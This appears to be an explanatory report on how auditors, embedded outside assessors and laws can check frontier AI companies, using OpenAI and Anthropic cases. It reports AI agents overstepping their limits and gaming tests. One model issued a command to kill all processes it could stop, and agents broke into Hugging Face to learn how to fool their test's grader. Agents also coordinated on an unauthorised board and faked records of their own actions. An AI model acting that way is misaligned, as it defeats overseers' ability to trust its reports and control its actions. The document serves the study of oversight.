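Deciding whether to restart a model calls for a different judgement, and speed matters less. Before OpenAI restored limited staff access, it replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. OpenAI may well have been right to call this minor, since the damage would probably have stayed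 on one machine. But it had a conflict of interest in grading the incident, because it wanted to use the model again.

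## How much do auditors, outside assessors and laws add?

OpenAI decided for itself that the command its long-running model had issued was minor. That judgement would have been more credible from someone who didn't want the model back in use. Such a person might be an internal auditor who works for the company but reports to its board, an outside assessor whom the company lets in, or a public official whom it can't keep out. Executives find it harder to silence people further from management, but those people usually see less of what happens inside the company.

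### Internal audit

Most listed companies use the Three Lines Model, in which internal auditors check the work of both the people who manage a risk and the specialists who oversee them. The auditors report to the board, usually through its audit committee. At an AI company, they would ask whether the safety team's tests could have found what the team was looking for.

According to Schuett, directors need to hear from the chief risk officer how large the risks are, and from the head of internal audit how far to trust the chief risk officer. In the invented case, auditors could compare the head of safety's memo with the logs and ask why nobody had reviewed the model's use by 3,000 employees. They wouldn't have to decide whether six bad runs in 400 made the model deceptive.

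His case for internal audit is mostly about incentives. The people who test a model during training are often the people building it, and a pause costs so much that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Holden Karnofsky later admitted that he felt this kind of pressure at Anthropic. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff interpret test results, or hire outside hackers to test the company's security. They could also take a worried employee's complaint to the board without any secrets leaving the company.

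Better information would also give directors more real authority. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, directors were informed in 20% of cases and the executive in 90%, so he effectively made 78% of the decisions. If auditors raised the directors' figure to 50%, his share would fall to 47%.

Schuett concedes that audits slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. But he argues that hasty launches are expensive too, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. This argument is weaker for a model that only the company's own staff use, because its faults are less likely to embarrass the company in public. Schuett also concedes that executives might capture the auditors and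 that hardly anyone is trained in both auditing and AI.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work through the practical choices.

Auditing the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, is the most likely to delay a launch, and goes out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as logs, access controls and incident response, stay useful for longer. Governance audits, which examine things like who decides, who hears about a problem and who can override whom, are the cheapest and stay useful longest. OpenAI's failures in 2026 suggest starting with the cheaper audits. In July, leaders didn't know what one of their teams had seen in May, and in September a training run continued for more than two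 hours after a reviewer had acknowledged an alarm. An auditor could have found both weaknesses without understanding how the model worked.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The company can then keep its most sensitive material among employees and still get some independent judgement.

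Developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases. Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing different subjects at different intervals. Auditors could probably check the rules on who signs a risk report once a year, but they would need to check a monitoring system more often if staff change it every week.

Auditors might have access only to policies and organisation charts, or also to internal reports, staff interviews and incident records, or to everything, including logs and code. More access improves their conclusions but increases the risk of a leak. Companies can reduce that risk by limiting how long auditors have access, or by making them read the most sensitive files in a secure room.

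Few frontier developers have tried internal audit. Seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's December 2025 study scored zero for it. Schuett notes that research in other industries links internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

Internal auditors can't stop a model themselves, but they can tell the board, which can. Executives shouldn't be able to dismiss the auditors, though they can slow them down a lot by answering questions late.

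### Outside assessors at Anthropic

Outsiders have tested finished models for years. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and then Sam Altman promised to go further, with embedded assessors who have access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that this access would let assessors watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

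The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought a good deal of control over what assessors could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a later Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started to receive access to Anthropic's internal systems. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

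METR can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. The last exception could matter a great deal, because Ryan Greenblatt and Mikita Balesni were worried over the summer about architectures in which models write down less of their reasoning. METR might notice that a model's written reasoning had become less informative without being allowed to find out why.

Anthropic's other assessors get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of assessors will see more and be able to publish without approval. Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and their safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic both expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which should help with the shortage of qualified assessors. But Accenture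 is paid to help businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial reason not to alarm them.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will test four claims:

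- training didn't encourage models to do this;
- demanding tests don't provoke it;
- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. Under the rules thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

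Suppose the researcher in the invented case worked at OpenAI and told Apollo about her six bad runs. Unless OpenAI had approved her in advance, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing the runs with her in any depth. Apollo could then look for the runs in the logs, but only if her model and the dates fell within the agreed scope. Otherwise, it would depend on OpenAI to confirm her account. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can also withhold material because sharing it would be technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

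The assessors' tasks and limits vary widely.

| Assessor and company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, privileged documents or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine efforts to control them | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff only |
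| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run to begin with, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,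 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Signatories agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is much easier than treating them like employees.

Thezvi's more important complaint is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo may discover that a model tried to disable its monitoring, but none of its tasks would lead it to discover that leadership had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice or classified a model just below a threshold. An internal auditor would look for such decisions. Transluce may come closer to doing this in early 2027, when it hopes to study how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

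The best of the assessors' terms is the right to describe what they couldn't see. If a company keeps refusing to confirm what its employees say, the pattern will be visible, and directors or officials can ask about it. But an assessor can't stop a model, and the company chose the assessor and can decline to renew the agreement.

### What METR learned about the Hugging Face break-in

METR had already shown what outsiders can add. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Greenblatt to investigate. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

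They found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their hacking test, not, as most press reports had said, to steal the answers. They had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding each other, but they believed that the program would also read their records to see whether they had solved each problem in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't switched on that check.

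The agents were trying to falsify the record of their own behaviour, which safety staff, auditors and assessors all rely on. If they had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have protected itself by hiding the answers better. METR estimated that about 7% of the records it studied contained faked actions. All the fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, though it couldn't rule out having missed more convincing ones.

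METR also published details OpenAI's report left out. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's report as almost entirely text, without the agents' messages or the instructions staff had given them. But OpenAI's report covered a longer period than METR's, including the days after the attack.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of the company's response. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the later break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

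The investigators were supposed to have two days on the premises. They began with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. When they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. They didn't learn until the last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others. If they had stopped after two days, they would have missed one of the main organisers of the activity they were investigating. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but it could have refused.

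Even in six days, the investigators couldn't read all of the thousand-plus extremely long records themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and might have lied without anyone noticing. Outside assessors who rely on a company's model to examine that model have the same problem as the chief executive.

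METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Their candour is reassuring, but any assessor who needs a company's invitation will have the same worry.

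In October, METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary with redactions that the reviewers couldn't disclose on their own.

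METR can also compare companies, which no internal auditor can do. For its *Frontier Risk Report* in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. After the break-in, METR asked companies to let investigators run the models involved and study how training had shaped them. It could do neither at OpenAI, because the company had locked away the main model and the origins of the misbehaviour were out of scope.

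### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

An assessor can also review the company's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a Risk Report under certain conditions. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models didn't yet meet those conditions, but it began trial reviews anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review, so requests no longer have to come from management.

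METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year, and SecureBio published a trial review of the report before August's. A reviewer with the full text can find weak arguments that readers of the public version can't see. But the reviewer starts from the risks Anthropic chose to analyse, and may not know about a model the company left out.

Anthropic's policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. This is close to the audit of governance that Gomez and colleagues describe, though an annual check may come long after a decision was made. Because it covers only procedure, it would catch a missing signature but not a bad judgement. Neither kind of review can block a model by itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could proceed despite a damning review, although the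 board and the trust would be in a good position to ask why. Anthropic could also amend its policy to drop the reviews, which would need the board's approval but not the trust's.

### What the law requires

Executives can't cancel a law. California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. In Europe, the AI Act sets legal duties, and companies can show they are meeting them by following a voluntary code of practice.

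| Law | Start | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act and code of practice, European Union | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

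SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company governs itself, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Officials therefore learn about dangers from models that have no customers, but they rely on the company's own summary.

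California can fine a company for breaking a promise in this framework. The threat of a fine makes the promise more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less, or to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. A million-dollar fine is small, only two and a half times the value of the computing credits METR used in six days.

The law's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could disagree about whether the break-in qualified.

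The European code addresses responsibility inside the company more directly. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to decide who will check that their risk management is adequate and report the results to the board or a similar body. Gomez and colleagues note that companies can choose how to do this, so an internal audit team is one option. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to both.

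Fines under the EU AI Act are large enough to get a chief executive's attention. A fine of 3% of annual sales would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which no auditor or assessor can do. But the Act may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research in California and never offers in Europe.

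### California against OpenAI

The best-known enforcement case so far relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in. He claims OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models.

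Bonta's complaint also revealed that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. METR's inquiry had covered one of those incidents, under terms that OpenAI set. An attorney general can issue a subpoena, as Bonta did in October, and doesn't need the company's invitation to investigate again.

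The state wants $2,500 for each violation, which would total only $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation. The total could be far higher if a court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could stop unsafe testing even if OpenAI's executives wanted to continue. The state is also suing the OpenAI Foundation, whose board committee oversees safety decisions.

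OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. No court has ruled yet. The break-in took place in July and the state sued in November. A trial could take years, and OpenAI will train several more models in that time.

OpenAI can settle the case but can't end it on its own. Congress could do more to change the state's position. The FRONTIER Act would move state frontier safety laws to the federal level, and the AI Kill Switch Act is meant to provide a way to shut down dangerous models. Neither had become law by early December.
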